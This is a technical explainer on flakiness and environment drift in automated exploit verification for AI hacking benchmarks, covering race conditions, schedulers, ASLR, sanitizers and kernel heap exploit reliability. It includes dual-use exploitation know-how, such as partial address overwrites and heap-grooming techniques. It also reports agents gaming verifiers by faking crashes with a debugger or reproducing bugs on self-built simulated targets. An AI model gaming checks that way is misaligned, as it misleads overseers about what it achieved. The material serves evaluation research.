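# Nondeterminism and environment drift in automated exploit verification

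## How an exploit is verified by running it, and what can vary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its developers meant to prevent, such as reading memory outside its own data or running an attacker's code. An exploit is an input or program that makes a vulnerability produce an observable effect. The most basic kind, a proof of concept (PoC), only shows that someone can trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the target. Automated exploit verification means running a submitted exploit and using another program, the verifier, to return pass or fail based on the result. Many benchmarks of AI agents' hacking skill work this way, and agents that hunt for bugs check their own findings the same way.

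The same exploit can pass on one run and fail on the next. The target's threads may run in a different order, the operating system may place data at different addresses, the machine may be busy, or a server may respond late. Over months, the target's libraries also change. Engineers tend to call all of this flakiness, although the causes need different remedies.

Verifiers for memory errors rely on a sanitizer, which is code that the compiler inserts to check risky operations. Without one, a C program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer will often keep running with no visible effect. When a sanitizer check fails, the program stops and reports the type of error and its location.

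The verifier also needs a target in a known condition. Benchmark builders usually ship the target as a container image, a stored file system that holds the program and its libraries. A host computer starts isolated copies of the image, called containers, which share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The image fixes the files, but the processor, the host kernel and the machine's other workload can still vary. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, is better suited to testing kernel bugs because a crash inside it does not crash the host.

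### One verification in CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of this type, built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 OSS-Fuzz projects. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source software and keeps the ones that expose bugs. (Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) gives the count as 1,506.) In the main setting, an agent receives a short description of the bug and the source code from just before the fix, and must produce a single input file that triggers the bug. The best score in the original experiments was 22%. By April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had reached 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

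A verification goes like this:

1. The benchmark builders locate the fix. OSS-Fuzz updates projects daily, so the fixing commit (a recorded change to the code) lies within one day's changes. Wang and colleagues ran a binary search through that day for the first commit at which the OSS-Fuzz input no longer triggered the bug.
2. They compile the program with sanitizers from the code before the fix and again from the code after it. The median fix touches seven lines in one file, so the vulnerable and patched builds are usually near twins.
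3. They run the OSS-Fuzz input, which serves as the reference exploit, on both builds to confirm that the task works.
4. The agent submits a candidate file through a script, which runs it on the vulnerable build. The agent gets back the program's printed output and its exit code, the number a program hands to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means a normal end. The agent can revise the file and try again, and its prompt tells it to stop once the exit code is not zero.
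5. For the score, the grader runs the file on both builds and applies a differential check: the file passes only if it causes a sanitizer crash on the vulnerable build and none on the patched build.

Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 agent-written PoCs that crashed patched builds. A verifier with only the vulnerable build would have had no simple way to tell such crashes from the intended one.

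The agent's stopping signal is looser than the grading rule. A program that rejects a malformed file may also end with a non-zero exit code, and an agent that takes the prompt literally would stop there without a working exploit. For their own set of 112 bugs in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) wrote scripts that return a non-zero code only for a crash associated with the vulnerability.

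Other verifiers check for a captured secret, known as a flag. In *ExploitGym*, for instance, each environment generates a fresh flag, which the agent must submit and cannot reach without running unauthorized code on the target. Comparing the submitted flag with the expected one is deterministic, which fits Yan's description of graders as "typically deterministic" in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, but the attack that obtains the flag runs on a live target and can fail. If submitting the flag is enough, an agent can retry an unreliable exploit until it works once, within its time limit, whereas a grader that reruns the exploit requires it to work again.

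### Pass probability, and three reasons a verdict changes

An exploit's pass probability, p, is the chance that a single run passes, given the exploit's exact bytes and a stated environment. An exploit with p = 1 always passes, one with p = 0 never does, and one with p strictly between 0 and 1 is flaky. Vals AI, which builds on CyberGym's method, assumes a high p by defining a PoC as an input that "reliably reproduces a vulnerability". Stanford AI Lab, whose BountyBench targets are more complicated, doesn't make this assumption and describes extra rounds of debugging on its tasks to "surface and fix any flaky behavior".

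Under a differential check p has two ingredients. Let v be the chance that the exploit crashes the vulnerable build and w the chance that it crashes the patched one. If the two runs are independent,

p = v(1 − w).

For an exploit that triggers only the intended bug, and a complete fix, w is zero and p is simply v.

Verification variance is how much verdicts differ when the same exploit is run repeatedly in the same environment. It exists only when the exploit is flaky. Environment drift is a change over time in the software or services around the target, which changes the exploit's probability of success, p, or stops the target from building. Agent variance arises because an AI agent writes a different exploit on each attempt, and each exploit has its own p.

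Published repeat experiments often mix the first and last of these. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel bugs, asked for PoCs, and then repeated the whole experiment under identical settings. The agent reproduced 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second. Eleven bugs were reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so 18 of the 100 verdicts changed. The researchers started their virtual machine from a snapshot, which gave every execution the same initial memory state, but the agent wrote new PoCs in the second run. Some verdicts presumably changed because the agent had a worse idea in one of the runs, and others because a sound PoC happened to miss, but the number of each can't be determined from the counts alone. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, treat the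 randomness of agents as a separate source of uncertainty and recommend running each agent several times per task. That is good advice, but it measures the combined variation from both sources.

A little algebra shows what would separate the parts. On a given task, let P be the pass probability of whatever exploit the agent writes. P varies from attempt to attempt, with mean q. The verdict is 1 or 0, and its variance splits in two:

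q(1 − q) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P).

The first term on the right is verification variance and the second is agent variance. Suppose one agent writes a perfect exploit half the time and a useless one otherwise, while another always writes the same exploit with p = 0.5. Both average 50% with a variance of 0.25, but the first agent's variance is all Var(P) and the second's is all E[P(1 − P)]. Rerunning the saved files tells the two agents apart, because only the first agent's files get the same verdict every time. Pu and colleagues' system keeps every generated PoC, so someone could run this test on the 18 bugs whose results flipped.

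### Hard cases

An exploit may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one, perhaps because the verifier's time limit expires first. This is not drift, because no software has changed. Whether it counts as verification variance depends on how the environment is defined. If the definition includes the machine, there are two environments, with p = 1 in one and p = 0 in the other, and the exploit is flaky in neither. If it includes only the container image, and a scheduler sends half the runs to slow hosts, then p = 0.5 and the exploit is flaky by definition. A value of p therefore means little without the hardware, load and time limit used to measure it. Le and colleagues report using 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and normal workloads.

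The case studies also show how easily a delay can be mistaken for inability, although this delay occurred while the agent was working rather than while an exploit was running. The coding agent, Claude Code, made a hidden safety call before each shell command. The setup did not route that call, so it hung for about 120 seconds every time. Large projects that needed many commands were affected most, and someone who saw only the timeouts would have blamed the model.

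An exploit that stops working after a library update is a simple example of drift. If p was 1 with the old library and is 0 with the new one, the exploit was never flaky. Rerunning it in the new environment can't reveal the change, because every run will fail. Comparing the old environment with the new one can, but only if someone kept the old one, which is the reason for pinning (fixing every dependency to an exact version). Drift can also make an exploit flaky, with p between 0 and 1, if the new library moves data around in memory so that the bad access sometimes lands on something harmless.

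Benchmark maintainers sometimes change the environment on purpose, with the same effect on old verdicts. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in which the official fix was incomplete, and replaced the patched build in each with the first version that fully fixed the bug. A PoC that bypassed the incomplete fix would have crashed the original patched build and failed the differential check, but the same PoC, unchanged, should pass with the replacement build.

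In the third case, an exploit passes because of an unrelated crash. The verdict may be stable, with p = 1, and still be wrong about what the agent found. Calling this flakiness hides the problem, which is a fault in what the verifier measures. Abdelnabi and colleagues give a fictional example in which an agent writes a test program with its own buffer overflow, the program crashes, and a grader that looks for any crash awards the point. Pu and colleagues found four real cases in which the agent caused a crash by using a debugger to alter kernel memory or call kernel functions directly, and they marked these as failures. In *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce flaws in the built-in software of connected devices, the most common failure across 450 runs was that the agent built a simulated target and "reproduced" the vulnerability there. *From Runnable to Verifiable*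 (2026) treats a run that prints a success marker as a lower grade of evidence than a reproduced vulnerability, and uses a patched version to tell them apart.

A differential check removes most unrelated crashes, as long as they are dependable. If the stray bug crashes both builds every time, then v = w = 1 and p = 0, as it should be. But suppose the stray bug is itself flaky and crashes either build with probability r. The formula then gives

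p = r(1 − r),

which is 9% at r = 0.1 and peaks at 25% when r = 0.5. In those runs the unrelated crash happens to appear on the vulnerable build and happens to stay away on the patched one, and the verifier records a clean pass. So nondeterminism can create false passes as well as false failures.

### What one run proves

A pass is genuine if the exploit triggered the intended bug in the real target. One genuine pass shows that the probability p of triggering the bug is above zero in that environment, even if every later run there fails. It is much weaker evidence of how large p is, since an exploit that works one time in twenty still has a 5% chance of passing its only run.

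A single failure is strong evidence against an exploit only if p, the chance that a working exploit passes a run, is high. Suppose a reviewer thinks a candidate is equally likely to work or to be worthless. If working exploits for this bug pass 90% of the time, one failure cuts the reviewer's confidence that the candidate works from 50% to about 9%. If they pass only 10% of the time, the same failure cuts it to about 47%. A verifier that runs each exploit once is therefore most likely to reject a working exploit on the bugs with the lowest p.

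The same asymmetry affects the differential check. A crash on the vulnerable build is directly observed, but a single run without a crash on the patched build is weaker evidence, because a flaky input may have failed to trigger a bug that is still there. Similarly, if a flaky reference input fails to crash a version that still contains the bug, the search for the fixing commit treats that version as fixed and picks too early a commit. Benchmarks that score patches rely even more on the absence of a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) requires an agent to find a bug, write a PoC that crashes the program, and then write a patch that stops the crash. If the PoC crashes the program only half the time, a patch that does nothing has a 50% chance of passing a single run of the last test. Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times on the patched program and require that no run ends in a vulnerability-related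 crash, citing bugs with unreliable triggers, such as race conditions.

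## Race conditions and thread scheduling

A thread is a sequence of instructions in a program that runs alongside others and shares their memory. A race condition is a bug that appears only when steps in different threads happen in a particular order. An exploit for such a bug sets the program's input but usually not the order of those steps, so the same input can crash the target on one run and do nothing on the next.

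Consider a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it back for reuse. Thread 1 copies the address of a shared object and then reads the object at that address. Thread 2 frees the object and, in the same step, clears the shared address. The same input allows three orders:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| copy, read, free | No error |
| copy, free, read | Use-after-free: thread 1 reads memory that no longer holds the object |
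| free, copy, read | Thread 1 copies an empty address, and crashes in a different way unless it checks for that |

The operating system's scheduler largely determines the order in which two threads' operations run, by assigning threads to processor cores and interrupting one thread to let another run. When both threads run at once on separate cores, small delays such as a slow memory access can also change the order.

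The race window is the time between the copy and the read. As a rough model, suppose the window lasts one microsecond and the free happens at a random moment within 10 milliseconds. Each attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the PoC makes 10,000 independent attempts in a loop, the run's pass probability p is about 63%. The pass probability of a race exploit therefore depends on both the bug and the number of attempts that fit into a run.

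The third order in the table caused a real crash in JFS, a Linux file system. Xu, Wolff and colleagues (2025) describe the bug in *Concurrency Fuzzing of the Linux Kernel with eBPF*. Developers had fixed a use-after-free by adding a lock, which stopped the free from happening during the window, but they had left out the check for an empty address, so the kernel could still crash if the free came first. Xu and colleagues ran a sequence of system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) 10,000 times under Linux's default scheduler and never saw the crash. With SECT, a scheduler they wrote to explore unusual orders, they reproduced it consistently in fewer than ten executions.

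Zero crashes in 10,000 runs puts p below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If "consistently" means 19 times out of 20, p under SECT was at least about 28%. The scheduler accounts for this almost thousandfold difference on the same bug. Linux's own scheduler is designed for fairness and speed, and it seldom produces the thread orders that expose a race. SECT runs only one of the test's threads at a time and can switch threads at extra points that Xu and colleagues inserted next to shared-memory accesses and locks.

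### A guarantee for randomized scheduling

A scheduler built for the purpose can have a provable minimum probability of triggering a race. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) bases this minimum on a bug's depth, d, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it. A bug that appears whenever one thread uses an object before another initializes it has d = 1. The use-after-free above has d = 2, because the copy must come before the free and the free before the read.

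Their scheduler takes three numbers: n, the most threads the program creates; k, the most steps it executes; and the depth d. It works like this:

1. Give the n threads random priorities.
2. Pick d − 1 steps at random from the k steps as change points.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. When a thread reaches a change point, drop its priority below all the starting priorities.

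One run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n k^(d−1)).

For two threads, 1,000 steps and the use-after-free, this is 1/(2 × 1000), or 1 in 2,000. Thread 1 must start with the higher priority (a chance of 1/2) so that it runs first and copies the address. The single change point must then fall right after the copy (a chance of 1/1000), so that thread 1 drops to the lowest priority, thread 2 frees the object, and thread 1 resumes and reads freed memory. The general proof likewise has a factor of 1/n for the starting priorities and a factor of 1/k for each change point.

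Depth matters far more than the number of threads. With n and k unchanged, the guaranteed chance of finding a bug is 1/2 at depth 1 and 1 in 2 million at depth 3. Even the lower chance is good given that such a program has roughly 2^1000 possible schedules. Flipping a coin at every step to choose the next thread would do much worse on some easy bugs. If a bug of depth 1 needs one thread to finish 100 steps before the other takes its first, the coin has to land the same way 100 times in a row.

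The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The input is fixed, and some order of the threads triggers the bug with that input. A PoC that never reaches the faulty code gains nothing from a better scheduler.
- The randomized scheduler controls the threads throughout and runs one at a time. Burckhardt and colleagues wrote their own because operating systems sometimes raise the priority of a waiting thread, and because two threads on separate cores both make progress whatever their priorities.
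- The values of n and k are true upper limits, and d matches the bug. A tester rarely knows d in advance, so their tool draws it at random.

This guarantee is also a worst case over all programs with those values, so the real chance is often higher. A verifier that runs a PoC in an ordinary container has no such guarantee, because the operating system's scheduler does not make these random choices.

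Burckhardt and colleagues compared their scheduler with two common ways of provoking races: stress testing, which repeats the program under heavy load, and adding random delays. They ran each stress test and each test of their own scheduler a million times. The table gives the chance of finding the bug in one run for four of their six programs.

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | Randomized scheduler | Guaranteed minimum |
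|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, a scientific simulation | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| Pbzip2, a compression tool | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad, a data-processing system | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

The Dryad bug is a use-after-free that never appeared in a million runs under heavy load, yet the randomized scheduler found it in about one run in six. That rate is far above the guaranteed minimum, partly because a bug can often arise in several ways, whose chances add up. On Barnes, the scheduler fell slightly short of the guarantee because the working version sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck in a waiting loop, a practical fix that the proof doesn't cover. The scheduler can still miss a bug in most runs, as it did with the queue's bug in 998 of every 1,000.

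Later methods have improved on Burckhardt and colleagues' 2010 scheduler. *Fray* (2025), a concurrency-testing platform for Java virtual machine programs, defaults to one of them, partial-order sampling, which outperformed that scheduler in an earlier comparison.

An AI agent can also work out which thread order to try. In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026), an agent read a program's code and records of its runs, guessed at a race, and wrote down the few ordering constraints that would trigger it. A scheduler then enforced those constraints and chose the remaining steps at random. On RaceBench, the largest of the paper's three benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best competing method in the same time. It also found six previously unknown bugs in real projects, three of which developers have confirmed.

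REINS distinguishes runs in which the threads never executed in the intended order from runs in which they did and the program still didn't crash. Only the second kind is evidence against the suspected bug. An ordinary verifier that checks only for a clean exit can't tell the two apart, and for a narrow race the first kind is usually more likely. When REINS triggers a bug, it saves the schedule so that someone can replay the crash, which amounts to submitting the thread order together with the input.

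### Races among real kernel bugs

Most verifiers do not control the schedule, and the kernel is where this hurts most. ARVO is a collection of old vulnerabilities in rebuildable form, and CyberGym draws on it. Its main dataset comes from OSS-Fuzz, but Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, also tried their method on syzbot, a Google service that tests the Linux kernel continuously and publishes the crashes it finds. They sampled 144 reports at random and set aside 44 whose kernel versions they could no longer reach from the main source tree. The other 100 came out as follows:

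| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the crash | 78 |
| Built and ran, but did not crash within the time limit | 20 |
| Failed to build | 2 |

Mei and colleagues attribute the 20 failed reproductions mainly to race conditions. In this sample, building an old kernel was a small problem compared with triggering the bug. Each report came with a reproducer, a small program that had triggered the crash on syzbot's machines, so p had been above zero there. A run that reaches the time limit without a crash doesn't show that p has fallen to zero. Some of the 20 might well crash with more time or more runs, and a different kernel configuration could explain others.

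Pu and colleagues took their 100 bugs from kernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for demonstrated attacks on the Linux kernel, so someone had already exploited every bug. Their system, K-REPRO, builds the kernel with a sanitizer from the commit just before the fix and gives the agent up to 10 hours to write a PoC. The agent can read the code, run programs in a virtual machine and inspect the kernel with a debugger. Each virtual machine starts from a snapshot, but the snapshot fixes only the initial state, so thread timing can still diverge after that.

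They tried two OpenAI models, both since superseded: GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its "XHigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at "Medium".

| Bugs | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Race conditions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Other bugs | 49 of 76 (64%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |

With either model, the success rate on races was less than half the rate on other bugs. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 24 races. Thread timing may not explain the whole gap, because races are also harder to understand from a fix and harder to write a PoC for. The agent has to work out which two operations collide and make them run at the same time. Pu and colleagues found that the debugger rarely helped with this.

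The repeat experiment used only XHigh, and its verdicts matched the first run's on 82 bugs, with 45 successes and 37 failures. Independent verdicts with the same success rates would have matched on only about 50, so the outcome depended heavily on the bug. Counting a bug as solved if either run solved it raises the total to 63. A third attempt at the 37 remaining bugs solved one more, and further attempts solved none, which gives the paper's figure of 64%.

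This stability applies to whole agent sessions, and it can hide very unstable PoCs. The scoring script checks for a PoC, a written report and at least one kernel crash anywhere in the virtual machine's logs. Suppose the agent writes a PoC that crashes the kernel in 10% of runs, and runs it 20 times during the session. The session then has an 88% chance of recording a crash, so two such sessions will usually agree, even though a single run of the finished PoC would most likely not cause a crash.

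The 18 changed verdicts still combine the effects of random variation in the agent and in thread scheduling, and only rerunning the saved PoCs would separate the two. Pu and colleagues do not report how many of those 18 bugs were race conditions, which would have given a first indication of how much scheduling mattered.

Of the bugs that K-REPRO never reproduced under any setting, 13 had public write-ups, which were used to diagnose the failures. The agent misunderstood the bug in eight cases, ran into environment problems in three, and failed to hit a short race window in only two. This count probably understates the role of timing, because a sound but unreliable PoC has a fair chance of crashing the kernel in at least one of many sessions, and a single crash would have kept its bug out of the sample.

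The same system did better on 85 bugs from syzbot, reproducing 57 (67%). Pu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to selection, because syzbot's set contains only bugs that an automated tool had already reproduced, which leaves out many complicated races. Syzbot could find only three of the 100 kernelCTF bugs. The races in ARVO's syzbot sample were therefore probably among the easier ones, and many still failed to appear in time.

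Google's kernelCTF rules have offered a $10,000 stability bonus for an exploit that captures the flag in at least 90% of runs. An automated job reruns the submitted exploit and reports its success rate. Because the exploit stays the same between runs, this rate estimates the probability that it will succeed on a given run on Google's machines.

### A crash without a stable reproducer

A bug in Linux's bonding driver, CVE-2026-31419, shows how these problems look to someone who has only a crash report. The driver combines several network interfaces into one. In broadcast mode, it sends a copy of each packet through every interface except the last, which gets the original to avoid making an extra copy.

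*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of events that triggers the bug. Suppose the group contains interfaces A and B. The sending thread gives A a copy of the packet. B is last, so it gets the original, which the kernel then frees. Before the sending loop ends, a second thread adds interface C. The sending thread moves on to C, which is now last, and uses the freed packet again. The bug doesn't occur if C joins before the sending thread reaches B, because B then gets a copy and only C gets the original. It also doesn't occur if C joins after the loop has ended.

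The bug went unnoticed from January 2022 to March 2026, although automated tools were testing the kernel throughout. Bajaj and colleagues explain that these tools favor inputs that reach new code. Each half of this race runs code that is easy to reach separately, so the tools don't favor a run that almost triggers the race over any other. The researchers found the bug after an AI agent identified related functions in the sending and configuration code and directed a testing tool at those functions.

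The crash report showed a use-after-free with no stable reproducer, and the location of the kernel crash didn't reveal the cause. The agent guessed that it was a race and wrote a PoC to check. It confirmed the cause several hours later, after many failed attempts. A verifier that accepted one candidate and ran it once could easily have rejected the correct explanation.

Experts also disagree about how reliably an attacker can trigger the race. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-31419* (2026), the bug's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, includes severity ratings from two organizations. The Linux kernel's team rates the attack's complexity as low, arguing that an attacker controls both threads and can make the race "reliably triggerable". Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rates it as high. Neither rating includes counts of attempts and successes. Both could be reasonable if a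 single attempt usually fails but an attacker can keep trying until one works.

The fix makes the driver count the interfaces before the loop starts and use that count to identify the last one, so an interface that joins during the loop no longer changes the result. In the notice for CVE-2026-31419, Whisonant (2026) gives the whole test plan for Ubuntu's version of the patch as "Compile and boot tested." This checks that the patched kernel compiles and starts, but it doesn't test the race. Running the PoC without a crash would have added little evidence unless someone had first measured how often it crashed the old kernel. The code is stronger evidence for the fix, because a reader can see that the count stays the same throughout the loop.

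## Memory layout, machine load and time limits

Even a single-threaded program can respond differently to the same exploit, because its code and data may sit at different addresses on each run. Much of this variation comes from address space layout randomization (ASLR), a defense in which the operating system picks new random positions for a program's code, libraries and data every time the program starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where a useful function is. Some exploits make the program reveal one address and calculate the others from it, so their pass probability p can stay close to 1. Other exploits guess the address. If 16 positions are equally likely and only one works, p = 1/16, or about 6%.

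Some real exploits have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding. Linux on ordinary PC processors allocates memory in 4,096-byte pages, and ASLR moves whole pages, so the lowest 12 bits of an address never change. An exploit that overwrites only the lowest two bytes (16 bits) of a stored address leaves the unknown upper part intact and has to guess only 4 bits, which have 16 possible values. Guessing 28 random bits, a common setting on 64-bit Linux, would succeed about once in 268 million runs.

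The strength of ASLR also depends on the host. Will Dormann reported on an Openwall mailing list (2024) that recent Linux kernels loaded a large enough library at the same address every time for 32-bit programs. An exploit that hardcodes that address could succeed every time (p = 1) on such a host and fail almost always on one that randomizes properly. Containers share the host's kernel, so the same container image can give either result depending on the host.

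The odds of guessing the heap layout correctly are harder to calculate. The heap is the memory where a program allocates objects while it runs. An exploit that writes past the end of one object usually needs a particular object right after it. Whether that object is there depends on what memory the program has already allocated and freed, and in what order. In the kernel, that history includes allocations and frees from every process on the machine.

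### Why sanitizers make verdicts steadier

Without a sanitizer, a read just past the end of a buffer crashes the program only if those bytes lie in a page that the program may not read. More often, the bytes belong to another object and the read succeeds. AddressSanitizer, the usual sanitizer for such errors, puts forbidden bytes around each object and checks every access against a record of them, so it reports the read even when the program would not have crashed. MemorySanitizer reports when a program acts on uninitialized memory, where the leftover value might cause a crash on one run but not on the next.

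Wang and colleagues count reads past the end of a heap buffer as 30.4% of CyberGym's bugs and uses of uninitialized values as 19.0%, together about half. Without sanitizers, the verdicts on many tasks with these bugs would depend on whatever happened to be in memory.

Debug builds, which contain extra internal checks, can similarly expose hidden errors. In one *ExploitGym* task, the supplied PoC crashed only the debug build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the release build reported an ordinary JavaScript error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still turned the bug into an exploit that ran code on the release build.

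A sanitizer can't report an access that never happens, so it still catches a race condition only when the thread timing triggers the bad access. AddressSanitizer can also miss an access that skips over the forbidden bytes around an object and lands inside another object.

Sanitizers also depend on memory layout, because they reserve large regions of addresses for their records. *Linux ASLR update crashes AddressSanitizer* (llbit, 2024) traced random crashes to an Ubuntu kernel update that had raised the number of random bits in memory addresses from 28 to 32. The Arch Linux bug report *Binaries built with libasan randomly segfault with kernel 6.7.arch3-1* describes a similar problem after another kernel upgrade. A program that only prints "Hello world" ran correctly once and crashed on the next run, and AddressSanitizer printed an error report for the crash. Returning to the older kernel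 fixed the problem.

A verifier could easily mistake this start-up crash for a vulnerability. If the crash occurs with probability r on each run, a worthless file passes the differential check with probability r(1 − r), as with any other stray crash. A perfect PoC always crashes the vulnerable build but fails the check whenever the patched build crashes at start-up, so it passes with probability p = 1 − r. These crashes can begin without any change to the container image, because their cause is in the host's kernel.

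ThreadSanitizer, which looks for unsafe sharing of memory between threads, had the same trouble. In *ThreadSanitizer*, a bug report on Ubuntu's Launchpad tracker, Dimitry Andric confirmed that the change from 28 to 32 bits was responsible. According to a later comment there, newer versions of ThreadSanitizer tolerate up to 30 bits and otherwise try to restart the program with ASLR switched off.

### ExploitGym and the return of variation

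An exploit that takes control of a program needs the program to keep running after the first memory error. A sanitizer would stop the program at that error, so a benchmark of such exploits cannot use sanitizers.

*ExploitGym* (May 2026) is the largest benchmark of this kind, with 898 tasks. Of these, 520 are on ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel. *ExploitGym* recompiled all the ordinary programs without sanitizers. The agent gets the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and must develop that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves the flag. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended bug. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes after this check.

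In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the defenses switched off. The researchers then switched the defenses on and reran only the tasks that each agent had solved. The table gives successes before and after this change.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
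| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Some of this drop would have happened without the defenses, because an agent that solves a task once doesn't always solve it again. In Pu and colleagues' repeat experiment on kernel bugs, the agent reproduced 45 of its 56 earlier successes, or 80%. A similar loss would take Mythos Preview from 157 to about 126. It actually fell to 45, so the defenses must account for most of the drop.

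The second set of counts probably includes some unreliable exploits. Agents got past ASLR partly by overwriting only part of an address and trying values for the low bits, the kind of guess described above. A captured flag counts the same whether the exploit works every time or one time in 16.

Several of the benchmark's settings could change the verdict on a fixed exploit:

- **Address randomization.** ASLR applies to ordinary programs and V8, and its kernel version, KASLR, moves the kernel at each boot. Either can make an exploit with a guessed address flaky.
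- **Stack canaries.** A canary is a secret value that the program checks to detect an overwritten return address. An exploit that overwrites it without knowing the value will almost always fail.
- **Access restrictions.** The V8 heap sandbox confines corrupted objects to one region of memory. The kernel tasks can also deny ordinary users the "user namespaces" that give them access to more kernel code. Neither adds much randomness. An exploit that needs what they block goes from working to not working.
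- **Host machine.** The experiments ran on Google Cloud machines with 96 or 288 virtual processors and on a server with two 96-core AMD chips. Differences in speed and load can alter thread timing and the kernel heap.
- **Processor and memory limits.** Each agent's container had 4 cores and 8 GB of memory. These limits mainly affect how fast the agent can compile and test, because the target runs separately. A 96-processor host has room for 24 such agents, though, and they can slow down the targets they share it with.
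- **The two-hour limit.** It cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%.

Switching off KASLR makes the kernel's own position predictable, but other activity still rearranges its heap.

### How reliable kernel exploits are

In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how machine load affects exploit success rates. They collected public exploits for 17 Linux kernel heap bugs, put all the bugs into the same kernel version, and tested the exploits in a virtual machine with two processors and 2 GB of memory. They ran each exploit 5,000 times on an idle system and 5,000 times on a busy one, where a web-server benchmark kept the processors about 81% occupied. With that many runs, the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.7 percentage points.

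For their baseline, they removed any tricks that the exploits' writers had added to improve reliability. The baseline exploits succeeded in 52% of runs on average when the system was idle and 26% when it was busy. The averages hide very different individual results:

| Vulnerability | Idle | Busy | Busy, with reliability techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-2636 | 95.96% | 93.26% | 98.80% |
| CVE-2016-8655 | 96.06% | 0.28% | 99.54% |
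| CVE-2017-11176 | 92.17% | 2.06% | 96.57% |
| CVE-2017-7184 | 33.51% | 5.37% | 77.74% |
| CVE-2017-15649 | 13.82% | 18.34% | 99.74% |
| CVE-2017-7308 | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.76% |

Load lowered the success rate of 15 of the 17 exploits. The exploits for the first two bugs look equally dependable on an idle machine, but on a busy one the first still works 93% of the time while the second works about once in 360 runs.

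The reason lies in how the kernel hands out memory. It divides its heap into slots of fixed sizes, and each processor keeps its own list of free slots. A typical use-after-free exploit frees an object and then immediately requests memory for its own data, hoping to get the same slot back. Zeng and colleagues found four ways for such plans to go wrong:

1. Earlier activity has shuffled the free slots, so objects don't end up next to each other as the exploit requires.
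2. The kernel moves the exploit to another processor to balance the load. The freed slot is on the old processor's list, but the exploit now draws from the new one's.
3. The kernel pauses the exploit between the two steps, and another process takes the slot.
4. The kernel delays freeing the object, so the exploit has to guess how long to wait.

Load makes the first three more likely. The idle system performed about one heap operation per second on each processor for 256-byte slots, while the busy system performed almost 58,000. For 96-byte slots, the busy system performed fewer than two per second. This difference may be one reason why load made some exploits much less reliable and barely affected others.

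The number of processors also affects the success rate. On a busy system, the exploit for CVE-2016-4557 succeeded in 23% of runs with two processors and 52% with four. More processors can also lower the rate, which fell from 32% to 19% for the CVE-2017-10661 exploit on an idle system. Doubling the memory to 4 GB made little difference to either exploit.

Better exploit writing removes much of this unreliability. Zeng and colleagues raised the average success rate to 97% on the idle system and 85% on the busy one by combining techniques such as keeping the exploit on one processor and filling many slots from many processes at once. So p depends on the exploit's author as much as on the bug, and a low p is weak evidence that a bug is hard to exploit.

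Seven of the 11 experts interviewed for the study believed that "defragmentation", which uses up the leftover free slots so that the kernel creates a fresh block, helps exploit every type of heap bug. It did help with most bugs that write past the end of an object, but it cut the success rate on an idle machine for CVE-2017-8824, a use-after-free, from 98% to 0.1%. An agent that follows the same advice could make a reliable exploit fail.

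The exact percentages are specific to an old kernel (version 4.15), one artificial workload and virtual machines. Repeating the experiment also takes a lot of machine time. Zeng, Chen and colleagues estimate in *K(H)eaps*, the public release of their test platform, that 5,000 runs for a single vulnerability occupy a 48-core machine for four to six days.

### Memory limits and timeouts

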